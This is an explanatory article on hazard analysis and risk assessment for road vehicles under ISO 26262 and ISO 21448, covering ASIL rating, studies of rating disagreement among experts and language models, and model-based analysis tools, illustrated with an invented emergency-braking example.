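# Model-based hazard analysis and risk assessment for road vehicles, with probabilistic and Bayesian methods

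## What is a hazard analysis and risk assessment of a vehicle function?

A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is an early step in developing a vehicle function such as automatic braking or lane keeping. Engineers use it to work out how the function could injure people if it malfunctioned, rate each of these hazardous events, and determine from the ratings how strictly they must develop the function. They do this before choosing the hardware or writing the software, so the results guide most of the later safety work.

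ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, sets the rules for hazard analysis and risk assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 2011 as the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic systems. The second edition, published in December 2018, extended it from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO 26262 is not law, but it has indirect legal force, as Schildbach explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). In the European Union, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even without fault. Germany, for example, makes an exception if the manufacturer can prove that the state of technology at delivery made the defect impossible to avoid or recognise. Experts regard ISO 26262 as a more or less complete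 record of that state of technology for functional safety.

### Faults and insufficiencies

Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people, so damage to the car does not count. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes from the 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. The definition sets no numerical threshold. Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure or unintended behaviour of the item with respect to its design intent. The item is the system, or combination of systems, that implements the function at vehicle level. The standard's scope therefore excludes the nominal performance of a system. It also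 excludes electric shock, fire, smoke and similar hazards, unless a malfunction directly causes them.

But a function can endanger people while every part of it works as designed. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) traces such hazards to functional insufficiencies: either the specification has a gap, or the sensors and algorithms do not perform well enough. The scope text names emergency intervention systems explicitly, includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes both cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 already covers. (ISO lists both standards as due for revision.)

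ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover hazards with different causes. Suppose that a car brakes hard for an object that is not there. If a memory fault has corrupted a distance value, the event belongs to ISO 26262. If the radar has picked up an echo from a steel bridge and a fault-free algorithm on fault-free hardware has classified it as a stationary car, the event belongs to ISO 21448. The people in the car behind are in the same danger either way, which is one reason ISO 21448 borrows its rating scheme from ISO 26262. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a study of how safety standards represent risk, found that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for the evaluation of risk. However, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that exposure in ISO 26262 refers to operational situations, whereas the figures in ISO 21448 apply it to scenarios without changing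 the definition.

### From the item to the hazardous event

Part 3 of ISO 26262 describes the concept phase, which consists of the item definition, the HARA and the functional safety concept. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applies this phase to nine driver-assistance and automation systems for a 40-foot city bus. The study, conducted for the US Federal Transit Administration, is one of the few published examples that show every step. Most manufacturers keep their ratings confidential for competitive and liability reasons.

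The item definition comes first. It describes what the function does, where its boundary lies, which other vehicle systems it interacts with, and what the engineers assume about its use. In an invented example, an automatic emergency braking function for a passenger car uses a camera and a radar to detect objects ahead. A decision unit combines their signals and calculates whether a collision is imminent, and a brake controller applies the brakes if it is. The item includes all of these components but not the driver's brake pedal.

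The engineers then list the operational situations the function may encounter, by speed, road type, traffic, weather and so on. Becker and colleagues used thirteen such categories. Engineers must judge how finely to divide the situations, because an analyst could make nearly any situation look too rare to matter by adding details. For example, "on a motorway with a car close behind" is common, but it becomes rare when narrowed to "on a wet motorway bend at dusk with a van close behind". ISO 26262 therefore requires situations broad enough to avoid inappropriately lowering the rating.

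Next, the analysts list the malfunctioning behaviours. A common technique is to apply a set of guide words to each function, such as "loss of function", "more than intended", "intermittent" or "when not requested". Becker and colleagues found 25 malfunctions for the bus's emergency brake, which has six functions, and 235 for all nine systems. Most of these malfunctions have the same effects on the whole vehicle as others, and together with a second method of analysis they gave only 18 distinct hazards. In the invented example, the guide word "when not requested" yields full braking with no object ahead, and the hazard at vehicle level is an unwanted, strong deceleration.

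Engineers rate each hazard in combination with the situations in which it can cause harm, and each combination is called a hazardous event. On an empty country road, the unwanted braking usually does little more than startle the driver, but on a motorway with a car close behind it can cause a rear-end collision. In the bus study, excessive propulsion was rated ASIL C, the second-highest integrity level, for adaptive cruise control, but ASIL A, the lowest, for automated parking in the depot, where the bus moves slowly and the operator has more time to react.

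Engineers must assess the item without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) sets out. For example, a plausibility check planned for the decision unit does not count, even if it would catch most false objects. Counting it would lower the requirements that engineers must later follow when developing the check itself. Measures outside the item may count towards controllability, provided that no common failure can disable both them and the item.

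### Severity, exposure and controllability

Each hazardous event gets three ratings. Severity (S) is the extent of the injuries, exposure (E) is how often the vehicle is in the situation, and controllability (C) is how easily the people involved can avoid the harm. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) gives the bands below from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The 2018 edition has the same classes.

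| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low: less than once a year for the great majority of drivers | Simply controllable: at least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low: a few times a year for the great majority of drivers | Normally controllable: at least 90% can usually avoid it |
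| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: once a month or more often for an average driver | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: fewer than 90% can usually avoid it |
| 4 | (no such class) | High: during almost every drive on average | (no such class) |

For severity, the standard refers to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) upwards. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the driverless-car company Waymo treats a collision as S1 if the probability of an injury of grade 1 or higher is at least 10%. Waymo estimates that probability from the direction of impact and each vehicle's change in velocity. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing driving automation, also uses change in velocity, which crash statistics connect to a range of injuries.

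Exposure rates how likely the driving situation is, but newcomers easily mistake it for how often the function fails. Engineers can look up the E classes of many situations in a catalogue from the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), but these are based on averages. A railway crossing is a rare situation for vehicles in general, but a bus whose route crosses the tracks meets it on every run. Becker and colleagues found no guidance in the standard on how to treat such a case.

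A high controllability class means little control. The rating covers other road users as well as the driver. Schildbach describes the driver as average, in suitable condition and with standard training. For city buses, Becker and colleagues often chose a lower class because the driver is a professional. When there is reasonable doubt about any of the three ratings, the rule is to choose the higher class.

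Here is the rating for the invented example, in which the emergency brake applies full braking on a motorway with no object ahead and a car close behind.

- The severity is S2. A rear-end collision at motorway speed can cause severe injuries, but the occupants wear belts and will probably survive.
- The exposure is E4, because a driver who uses motorways has another car close behind on almost every trip.
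- The controllability is C3. The outcome depends on the driver behind, who has no reason to expect the braking, and fewer than 90% of drivers would stop or swerve in time.

These ratings are illustrative and are not based on crash data or driving trials. The severity rating is the most debatable. If a car hits another of equal mass at a speed difference of 50 km/h and the two move on together, each changes its velocity by about 25 km/h. If the vehicle behind is instead a truck ten times as heavy, at the same speed difference, the struck car changes its velocity by about 45 km/h, and a rating below S3 is hard to justify. A higher speed difference between two cars would have the same effect.

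### From three ratings to one level

The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Below A lies QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality practice suffices and ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures. The full table, for all classes above zero, is this:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
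|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach gives a shortcut that reproduces every cell of the table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C, 10 is D, and any lower sum is QM. If any class is zero, the event gets no ASIL, whatever the sum. Of the 36 combinations of nonzero classes, 18 are QM, eight are A, six are B, three are C and one is D.

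Adding the class numbers makes sense if each class stands for a power of ten, because adding classes then multiplies probabilities. The controllability classes suggest this reading, since at most 1% of people fail to avoid the harm in C1 and at most 10% in C2, a factor of about ten. The exposure classes range from less than once a year to almost every drive, in uneven steps of very roughly that size. Severity fits this reading less well, because its classes rank injuries without defining how many light injuries are equivalent to one death.

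For the phantom braking, the sum is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, which is ASIL C. If the severity were S3 instead of S2, the sum would be 10 and the event would be ASIL D. Both levels appear in published ratings. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking under ASIL C and others under ASIL D. The industry guideline SAE J2980, which Becker and colleagues used for comparison, puts excessive braking in passenger cars at B to C, so ASIL D is above its range. Changing any rating by one class moves an event by one level, and experts who rate the same event differ by a class or more.

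### Safety goals and the time to react

Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement for the item. In the example, the goal could be "The function shall not brake the vehicle strongly when there is no object ahead (ASIL C)." A goal describes what must not happen at vehicle level and does not specify the technical means. A goal that covers several hazards takes the highest ASIL among them. A hazard may also need more than one goal; the bus study derived 21 goals from its 18 hazards. Engineers then use the goals to derive functional safety requirements for the parts of the item, and these inherit the ASIL of the goal.

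A safety goal has a safe state, an operating mode without unreasonable risk that the item can enter after a failure. The emergency brake can release the brakes, switch itself off and warn the driver, who can still brake with the pedal. Schildbach remarks that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes functions like this one, which are safe once switched off, and that an automated vehicle without a driver to take over cannot be made safe this way.

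The item must also reach the safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. In the example, the interval begins when, for instance, the corrupted distance value arises in the decision unit, and it ends when the braking is strong enough to endanger the car behind. At a deceleration of 9 metres per second squared, the car loses about 10 km/h in the first 0.3 seconds and about 32 km/h in the first second, so the item has only a fraction of a second to detect the fault and release the brakes.

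### What an ASIL measures

An ASIL, such as ASIL D, sets how much effort developers must spend on keeping the probability of a malfunction low. It does not measure how rarely the system fails, because the engineers performing the HARA assume that the malfunction has happened. They then rate how common the situation is, how few people can avoid the harm and how bad the harm is. Nobody could supply the probability of the malfunction itself at this point, because the system does not exist yet. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the ASIL as the degree of rigour required, for instance in testing techniques and documentation. According to *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), the level also determines which kinds of safety analysis the standard recommends or requires.

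Khastgir and colleagues reproduce a list from Part 6 of the standard that shows how strongly it recommends each software test method at each level. Tests against the requirements are "highly recommended" at every level. A back-to-back comparison of the model with the code is recommended for A and B and highly recommended for C and D. Fault injection, in which testers introduce errors on purpose, is highly recommended only for D. So if the phantom braking moves from S2 to S3, it needs more testing and costs more. Khastgir and colleagues see this cost as a constant pressure on the industry to assign lower ratings.

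Numerical targets apply later, to hardware. Schildbach gives the target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT (one failure in ten million hours) for ASIL B and C, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. These are design targets, and in Schildbach's view finished systems do far better. They do not cover software, whose errors are systematic, so a coding mistake produces the same wrong output each time the same conditions recur. The required rate for a level also depends on what the rate is used for. To reuse a component based on its field record, a manufacturer must, according to Schildbach, show an incident rate below 1 FIT for ASIL D, a tenth of the hardware target for that level.

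The rating also does not measure the risk of the vehicle as a whole. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require developers to quantify the net risk of a system or to examine how the risks of unrelated hazards relate to one another. A car may therefore go on sale after its developers have met twenty safety goals, each at its proper ASIL, without anyone having added up the risks that remain.

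## Do experts and language models give the same hazard the same rating?

ISO 26262 defines its severity, exposure and controllability classes in words and leaves engineers to apply them. If two competent teams rate the same hazardous event differently, how strictly the system must be developed depends partly on which team rated it. A method is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, whether by different people or by the same people on another occasion. If two teams disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but a reliable rating can also be wrong because teams can make the same mistake.

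### A workshop with twelve practitioners

The most direct test is a workshop that Khastgir and colleagues at the University of Warwick held with twelve practitioners from Europe and North America. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in the international committee discussions on ISO 26262, and the other four were engineers who applied functional safety in development. Most came from suppliers, two from vehicle manufacturers and one from research.

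The participants rated two hazardous events involving a driverless pod, a small vehicle with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. The pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist in one event and brakes without reason in the other.

Three groups of four discussed both events in four rounds of 25 minutes. In each round, every group had to agree on ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, and on the resulting ASIL. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds, keeping one moderator at each table. Before the third round, they handed out rules for severity and controllability. The table lists the three groups' ratings from lowest to highest, or their spread.

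| Round | Rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In round two, all three groups gave the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist the highest severity, S3, but one group arrived at QM and the other two at ASIL C. An S3 event is rated ASIL C only if its exposure and controllability numbers add up to 6, and QM only if they add up to 3 or less or if either is zero. The three-level gap therefore came entirely from the exposure and controllability ratings.

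In round four, the three groups agreed less than their shared rating of ASIL A suggests. Two rated the severity of the unwanted braking S1 and the third rated it S2. The third group must therefore have chosen a lower class for exposure or controllability, which offset the higher severity.

Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rules for exposure because they and a separate panel of experts expected every group to choose E4. But the groups' exposure ratings for the collision event varied more than their severity or controllability ratings.

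The rules were lookup tables. For severity, a group looked up the type of obstacle, the pod's speed and the speed of the other party. A pod travelling faster than 16 km/h that hits a pedestrian moving at less than 2 km/h gets S2, and the rating is S3 if the pedestrian is moving somewhat faster. For controllability, the inputs were the pod's emergency deceleration, the distance to the obstacle, the time to collision and the pod's speed. Some entries are hard to explain. With strong brakes, an obstacle less than 6 metres away and less than a second to collision, a pod below 11 km/h gets C2, but a pod at 11 to 16 km/h gets C1, which means the situation is easier to control.

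The participants were told not to question the rules, but they could interpret them. The organisers had also shortened the tables for the workshop, for instance by leaving out the type of collision, and the groups filled the gaps with their own assumptions. Controllability ratings varied more when participants used the rules than when they didn't.

A study of this size can show that qualified people sometimes differ by as much as three levels on one event, but not how often this happens in industry, where a team has more time and knows its own product. It is also weak evidence on whether rules help, because the same twelve people rated the same two events four times and no comparison group continued without rules. The agreement in round four may simply have come from an hour and a half of discussion. Khastgir and colleagues see signs of improved reliability but say they did not test whether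 the rules give correct ratings.

### Other tests of agreement

Junior engineers did better in a study with a more conventional component. In *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems*, Beckers, Holling and colleagues (2016) asked eight master's students with part-time jobs in the car industry to analyse an electronic steering column lock using a set of templates. Most had never done an ISO 26262 risk assessment. On average, they filled in 84% of the fields in the rating step correctly, judged against an earlier analysis by experts. Five students got all eight fields right, but one got only four and another only three.

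The students scored 87.5% in the rating step when they worked in groups, which was not a significant improvement. The groups discussed only the hazard they considered most severe, so the two figures measure slightly different work. The method's developers had also just taught it to the students and given them the standard's examples for each class. The result shows that people can learn to reproduce a reference analysis, which is easier than agreeing without one.

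People with more expertise do not necessarily agree more in their ratings. In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler compared 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments with 33 people who had little or no experience of driver assistance. Everyone drove a simulator through eight critical situations, such as an unwanted pull on the steering wheel, and rated how disturbing each one was.

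The researchers expected the experts' ratings to vary less than those of ordinary drivers. The spread differed significantly in only one of the eight situations, and eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. The experts tended to give more critical ratings, and this difference was significant in three situations. When the two groups rated the situations a second time, their ratings shifted by similar amounts, so the order in which a panel sees the events may affect its ratings. The scale measured disturbance rather than the C classes of ISO 26262, but the study does not support the idea that a panel of experts can replace a larger number of ordinary drivers.

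Finished industrial work also contains inconsistent ratings. In the dissertation *SAHARA* (Kemmann, 2015), a program compared 148 driving situations from nine industrial case studies and found 19 inconsistent exposure ratings, or 13%. A rating is inconsistent if, for example, a special case has a higher exposure than the general situation that contains it. Four experts had already spent about two weeks checking the ratings by hand. The program took about five minutes, though someone first had to enter the situations in a structured model.

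### Why the ratings differ

Many disagreements start with assumptions that nobody has written down. In the Warwick workshop, the groups made different assumptions about the pod and its surroundings before they rated anything. One group attributed the differences to people's training and experience. Another said that experts from different cultures see severity and exposure differently. In the invented example of phantom braking on a motorway, controllability depends on how closely the driver behind is following and whether they are paying attention. An analyst who imagines an alert driver two seconds behind may choose C2, while one who imagines a tailgater will choose C3.

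Exposure is also ambiguous because engineers can measure it by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time. Kemmann reproduces the time thresholds from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, in which less than 1% is E2, 1% to 10% is E3 and more than 10% is E4. Many commuters join a motorway on almost every trip, which suggests E4 by frequency. But if joining takes ten seconds of a half-hour drive, it fills about 0.6% of the time, which suggests E2. For an event rated S2 and C3, E4 gives ASIL C and E2 gives ASIL A. Traffic measurements can supply both figures, but the analyst still has to choose between them.

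How an analyst divides up situations can have the same effect. Suppose that a car spends 12% of its operating time on motorways with another car close behind. By share of time this situation is E4, and the phantom braking gets ASIL C. The analyst then divides it by weather, light and road curvature into fifteen variants, each taking up 0.8% of the time. Every variant is now E2 and gets ASIL A, although the car, the traffic and the danger have not changed.

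ISO 26262 rules out such splitting, but someone still has to decide how much detail is too much. Kemmann proposes that a situation should include enough conditions for the hazard to end in an accident, and only those that are necessary for it. By this test, the car behind is included because a rear-end collision can't happen without it, while dusk is left out because the collision can happen in any light.

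Czerny, Suchala and Runyon (2014), in *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination*, argue that engineers should rate the exposure of a combination of conditions, because harm usually requires several at the same time. The standard's example tables list single situations and can therefore give an exposure rating that is too high or too low.

The two positions are compatible as long as every condition in the combination is necessary. Conditions that make the harm worse or more likely without being necessary are more difficult. For example, a rear-end collision can happen on a dry road, but a wet road lengthens the braking distance of the car behind. If an analyst rates the wet motorway separately, the exposure may fall from E4 to E3. The wet case then stays at ASIL C if the severity rises from S2 to S3, or drops to ASIL B if the severity stays at S2, and careful analysts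 could defend either result.

A plain misunderstanding can also lower a rating. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) reports ASIL C for some events, mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads. Its authors object that the malfunction itself would rarely occur at high speed on a city road, and that unnecessarily high ratings make testing more expensive and the system more complex. But exposure concerns the driving situation and not the fault. Kemmann writes the risk as

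risk = (λ × E × C) × S,

where λ is the failure rate of the item. The HARA leaves λ out, and an analyst who lowers the ASIL because failures will be rare is assuming the very thing that the ASIL is there to secure.

The cruise control analysis also shows how cost can enter the argument. Khastgir and colleagues claim that cost pushes ratings down, and *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* quotes this claim, but neither work measures how strong the effect is. Other influences work in the opposite direction, such as the rule to choose the higher class when in doubt and the BMW experts' more critical ratings.

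### What SAE J2980 adds

SAE J2980, a recommended practice first issued in 2015, is the main published aid for making ratings more uniform. The current edition, SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), presents a method for determining the ASIL, with example results. It covers only collision hazards of systems that control the vehicle's motion. SAE International gave these systems priority because their hazards generally have higher ASILs than those of other systems.

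Khastgir and colleagues found that the 2015 edition gave too little guidance. It had one table for deriving severity from the speed and type of collision, and in their reading it had no guidance on exposure or controllability. Differences in those two ratings separated QM from ASIL C in round two of their workshop. A team can also compare its own rating with published example results, but the range of ASIL B to C for excessive braking still leaves a choice between two levels.

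### Language models on 3,000 industrial cases

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can produce a complete HARA table in minutes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the models' ratings in *SAFARI*, using 3,000 cases they collected from industrial projects. The cases all involve the same malfunction, unrequested drive force or torque, but differ in manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speeds and the position of other road users. Certified safety engineers had originally rated the cases in workshops.

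Two engineers reviewed every case in the benchmark after a joint training phase. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. This figure covers written descriptions as well as ratings, and the reviewers were checking existing annotations instead of creating their own. Wu and colleagues do not correct the figure for chance agreement, which can be high when one answer is much more common than the others.

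The researchers then tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Every case came with three solved examples. GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1 for the ASIL, 0.261, with an accuracy of 41.5%.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a level is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For ASIL B, precision is the share of the model's B answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true B cases that the model rates as B.

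Suppose that 80 of 100 events are rated QM, ten A, six B and four C. A program that always answers QM has an accuracy of 80%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.22 because its F1 is 0.89 for QM and zero for the other three levels. SAFARI also has four levels, from QM to C, so a program that gives the same answer every time can never have a macro-F1 above 0.25. The best model scored barely higher than that.

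The models did best on severity, with a top macro-F1 of 0.514, and worse on exposure (0.318) and controllability (0.216). They also had to describe each hazardous event in words. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions but rate the events badly. Their claim about the descriptions needs qualifying, because although the models almost always named the right people at risk, the best score for the chain of causes leading to the event was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1.

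### When models write out their reasoning

Wu and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. It raised the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that the nine models together wrongly rated as QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. In a real project, each of these errors would remove the special safety measures that ISO 26262 requires.

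With written reasoning, the accuracy of one Qwen3.5 model rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, the highest in the test. But accuracy can rise even when a model misses more of the dangerous cases, because the levels in the data are skewed towards QM and a model that answers QM more often gets more of the many harmless cases right. Scores for severity and controllability fell for all nine models with written reasoning, although eight of them got better at estimating the fault-tolerant time interval, which is a number rather than a class.

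Wu and colleagues read through typical mistakes and found two patterns. In their descriptions, models left out details that affect the danger. In one case the expert described a car on a downhill road colliding with a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model wrote of a straight road and did not mention the distance. (The summary of that case in the paper's appendix does not mention a slope either.)

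Models often misjudged controllability. In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h towards a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated controllability C1, which gave the event ASIL B, but the model rated it C3, which gave ASIL D. The experts' rating makes sense because a driver who reacts within a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops from 40 km/h in about 21 metres, provided that the brakes can overcome the unwanted drive force. The model's mistake would have added expense, which is less serious than the deaths a false QM could cause.

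A simple set of rules without a language model serves as a baseline. The rules rate severity S3 for any pedestrian or cyclist and otherwise base it on the difference in speed. Exposure starts at E4 on urban roads and highways and drops one class in bad weather or poor visibility. Controllability is C2 if there is no driver or the other road user is too close, and C0 otherwise. The rules reached a macro-F1 of 0.171 for the ASIL, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. They beat 13 combinations on controllability and none on exposure. The best model beat the rules on every rating.

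Newer models have appeared since, so these scores do not show what the best current models can do.

### Comparing people with models

The reviewers' 90% is a rate of agreement, so it is more comparable to the best model's accuracy of 41.5% than to its macro-F1 of 0.261. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the reviewers checked finished annotations, while the models had to produce ratings themselves.

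The Warwick groups also produced their own ratings. In the two rounds without rules, only two of the twelve pairs of group ratings matched. That is a lower rate than the best models achieved, but it comes from two events with an unfamiliar vehicle and little information. A fair comparison would have several engineers rate the SAFARI test cases from scratch, with the same information as the models. Wu and colleagues report no such test, so we can't tell how much of the models' error reflects poor judgement and how much reflects cases on which engineers would also disagree.

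Other work uses the models as assistants and leaves the decision to engineers. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* describes an early attempt to automate the HARA in an industrial workflow, where expert review remained necessary. *AI-enabled DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) uses a chain of prompts to generate malfunctions and driving scenarios from the item definition, combine them into hazardous events, rate the severity and write safety goals. Experts then review the results. Fraunhofer IESE's *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* presents LASAR, a tool in which a language model helps engineers explore driving situations. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compares hazard analyses and safety goals from language models with those of experienced engineers in a series of case studies.

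In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), several language models from different companies carried out a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in control loops. They agreed in substance on what could go wrong but differed in how many items they listed. For automatic emergency braking, DeepSeek-V3 listed eight possible losses, including rear-end collisions after unintended braking, but also warranty claims and regulatory fines, which do not count as harm under ISO 26262.

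The tool in that study also analysed itself, and the hazards it listed included made-up or misapplied safety standards and differences between runs that the user never learns about. These differences are similar to an expert changing a rating from one day to the next, but they are much easier to check because an engineer can run the same analysis twenty times in an afternoon and count how often the ASIL changes.

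## How is a hazard analysis built from a model of the vehicle function?

Kemmann reports that engineers usually describe driving situations in free text and keep them in lists, such as a spreadsheet with one row for each hazardous event. People can read such a list easily, but a program can't detect that "wet motorway" in one row and "highway, rain" in another mean the same thing.

A system model holds the same information as separate, linked elements, each with a type such as function, malfunction, situation or safety goal. A tool can therefore check rules across the whole analysis, for instance that every safety goal links to at least one hazardous event and has the highest ASIL among the events it covers.

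Checking ratings against a simple rule can reveal serious mistakes. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) reproduces six hand-made ratings for a racing car from ITK Engineering documents. Two of the six ASILs do not follow from the classes listed beside them. An unintended engine start in the pit lane has S2, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL A, but the table lists ASIL B. An unintended start in a workshop, where it can injure mechanics, has S2, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL B, but the table lists QM.

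A spreadsheet formula could catch both errors, but the links between model elements are harder to reproduce in a spreadsheet. If engineers change the brake controller, a tool can follow these links from the controller to its malfunctions, to the hazardous events they cause, and to the safety goals that need another look.

### Modelling languages

Carmakers, suppliers and tool vendors jointly developed EAST-ADL, a language for describing the architecture of a vehicle's electronics and software. It has ready-made elements for the item, the hazard, the operational situation, the hazardous event and the safety goal. A hazardous event has fields for its three ratings, its ASIL and the assumptions behind them, which analysts often leave unwritten.

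In *Final proposal for extension of meta-model for hazard and environment modeling*, part of the European research project SAFE, Baumgart, Suerken and colleagues (2013) found gaps in EAST-ADL. An analyst could attach an operating mode, such as "standby", to a hazardous event but not to the item, so no tool could check whether the item had that mode. EAST-ADL also had no formal notation for situations, and its element for malfunctions was not connected to the item's architecture.

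The SAFE extension adds these features and divides each situation into the contributions of the driver, the environment and other road users. For suppliers, it provides a second description of each danger at the boundary of the item. For example, a car manufacturer would describe phantom braking as unwanted deceleration of the car, while the supplier of the brake controller would describe it as unwanted brake pressure.

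SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, is a general-purpose alternative whose second version, SysML v2, has an annotation for risk in its standard library. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) uses this annotation to attach a collision risk to an uncertain step in a system's behaviour. The annotation records an overall risk level and, optionally, technical, schedule and cost risks. It does not record severity, exposure or controllability, so a HARA in SysML v2 needs additional elements. *OpenCar*, by Post, Koch and colleagues, provides a SysML v2 library for a car's wiring and data network. The library supports safety analysis in line with ISO 26262 and early estimates of delays, cable length, cost and weight.

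### From functions to malfunctions

The analysis starts with a list of functions and their outputs. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* links every functional component in its SysML model to at least one requirement, so an engineer can trace a malfunction to the requirement it violates. The study then applies six guide words to five functions, such as delivering the requested power to the wheels. The guide words are loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, wrong direction, unintended activation and failure to update.

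The emergency brake in the invented example has three functions. Applying five guide words to each gives 15 malfunctions, and the table shows how each one affects the car.

| Function | None | Too much | Too little | Too late | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect objects ahead | No braking | Braking too strong | Braking too late | Braking too late | Unwanted braking |
| Decide whether to brake | No braking | Braking too strong | Braking too weak | Braking too late | Unwanted braking |
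| Apply the brakes | No braking | Braking too strong | Braking too weak | Braking too late | Unwanted braking |

For detection, "too much" means the sensors place an object closer than it is, and "too little" means they place it further away. The 15 malfunctions have only five different effects, which are the vehicle-level hazards. For example, phantom braking can result from a false object, a false decision or a brake controller that acts without a request.

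Precise wording can shorten the list of hazards further. Dobi and colleagues rewrote 12 of 15 hazards for a truck's drive train in fixed sentence patterns of the form "if the vehicle is in this mode and this happens, then that follows". This revealed that "unintended stopping" was a special case of "unintended deceleration", and that an unintended start below 5 km/h was a special case of an unintended start.

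The definition of unintended acceleration refers to unrequested torque at the drive axle, because the patterns also showed that a rise in speed is the wrong criterion. A truck gains speed rolling downhill without any fault, and may lose speed going uphill even while a fault is driving the wheels.

### From conditions to situations

A model of driving situations needs a defined vocabulary because free text is often ambiguous. Kemmann gives the example of "ice", which one analyst may use to mean cold weather and another to mean a slippery road. For a braking hazard, the model should record the friction between tyre and road, which is the relevant physical quantity.

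Kemmann and Mario Trapp first presented their method, SAHARA, in 2011. It stores the vocabulary in an ontology, which is a structured set of concepts and the relations between them. In the dissertation, Kemmann fills this ontology with about 200 factors from roughly 300 descriptions of situations, most of them from industrial projects. Each factor belongs to a class. "Foliage", for instance, is classed as a natural ground covering, which is part of the environment. The ontology also stores relations between factors, for example that a speed above 100 km/h is highly unlikely in a city.

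*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) presents a more recent ontology, which represents a scene using entities, characteristics that describe them in words, and parameters that give the characteristics numbers. In the phantom braking example, the entity would be the vehicle behind, the characteristic would be "close", and the parameter would be a distance of 15 metres. An analyst can start with words and add the numbers later without changing the structure.

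The emergency brake example uses five conditions.

| Condition | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway, country road, city street |
| Speed | Under 50 km/h, 50 to 100 km/h, over 100 km/h |
| Weather | Dry, rain, snow or ice |
| Ahead | Nothing, a vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist |
| Behind | Nobody close, a vehicle close |

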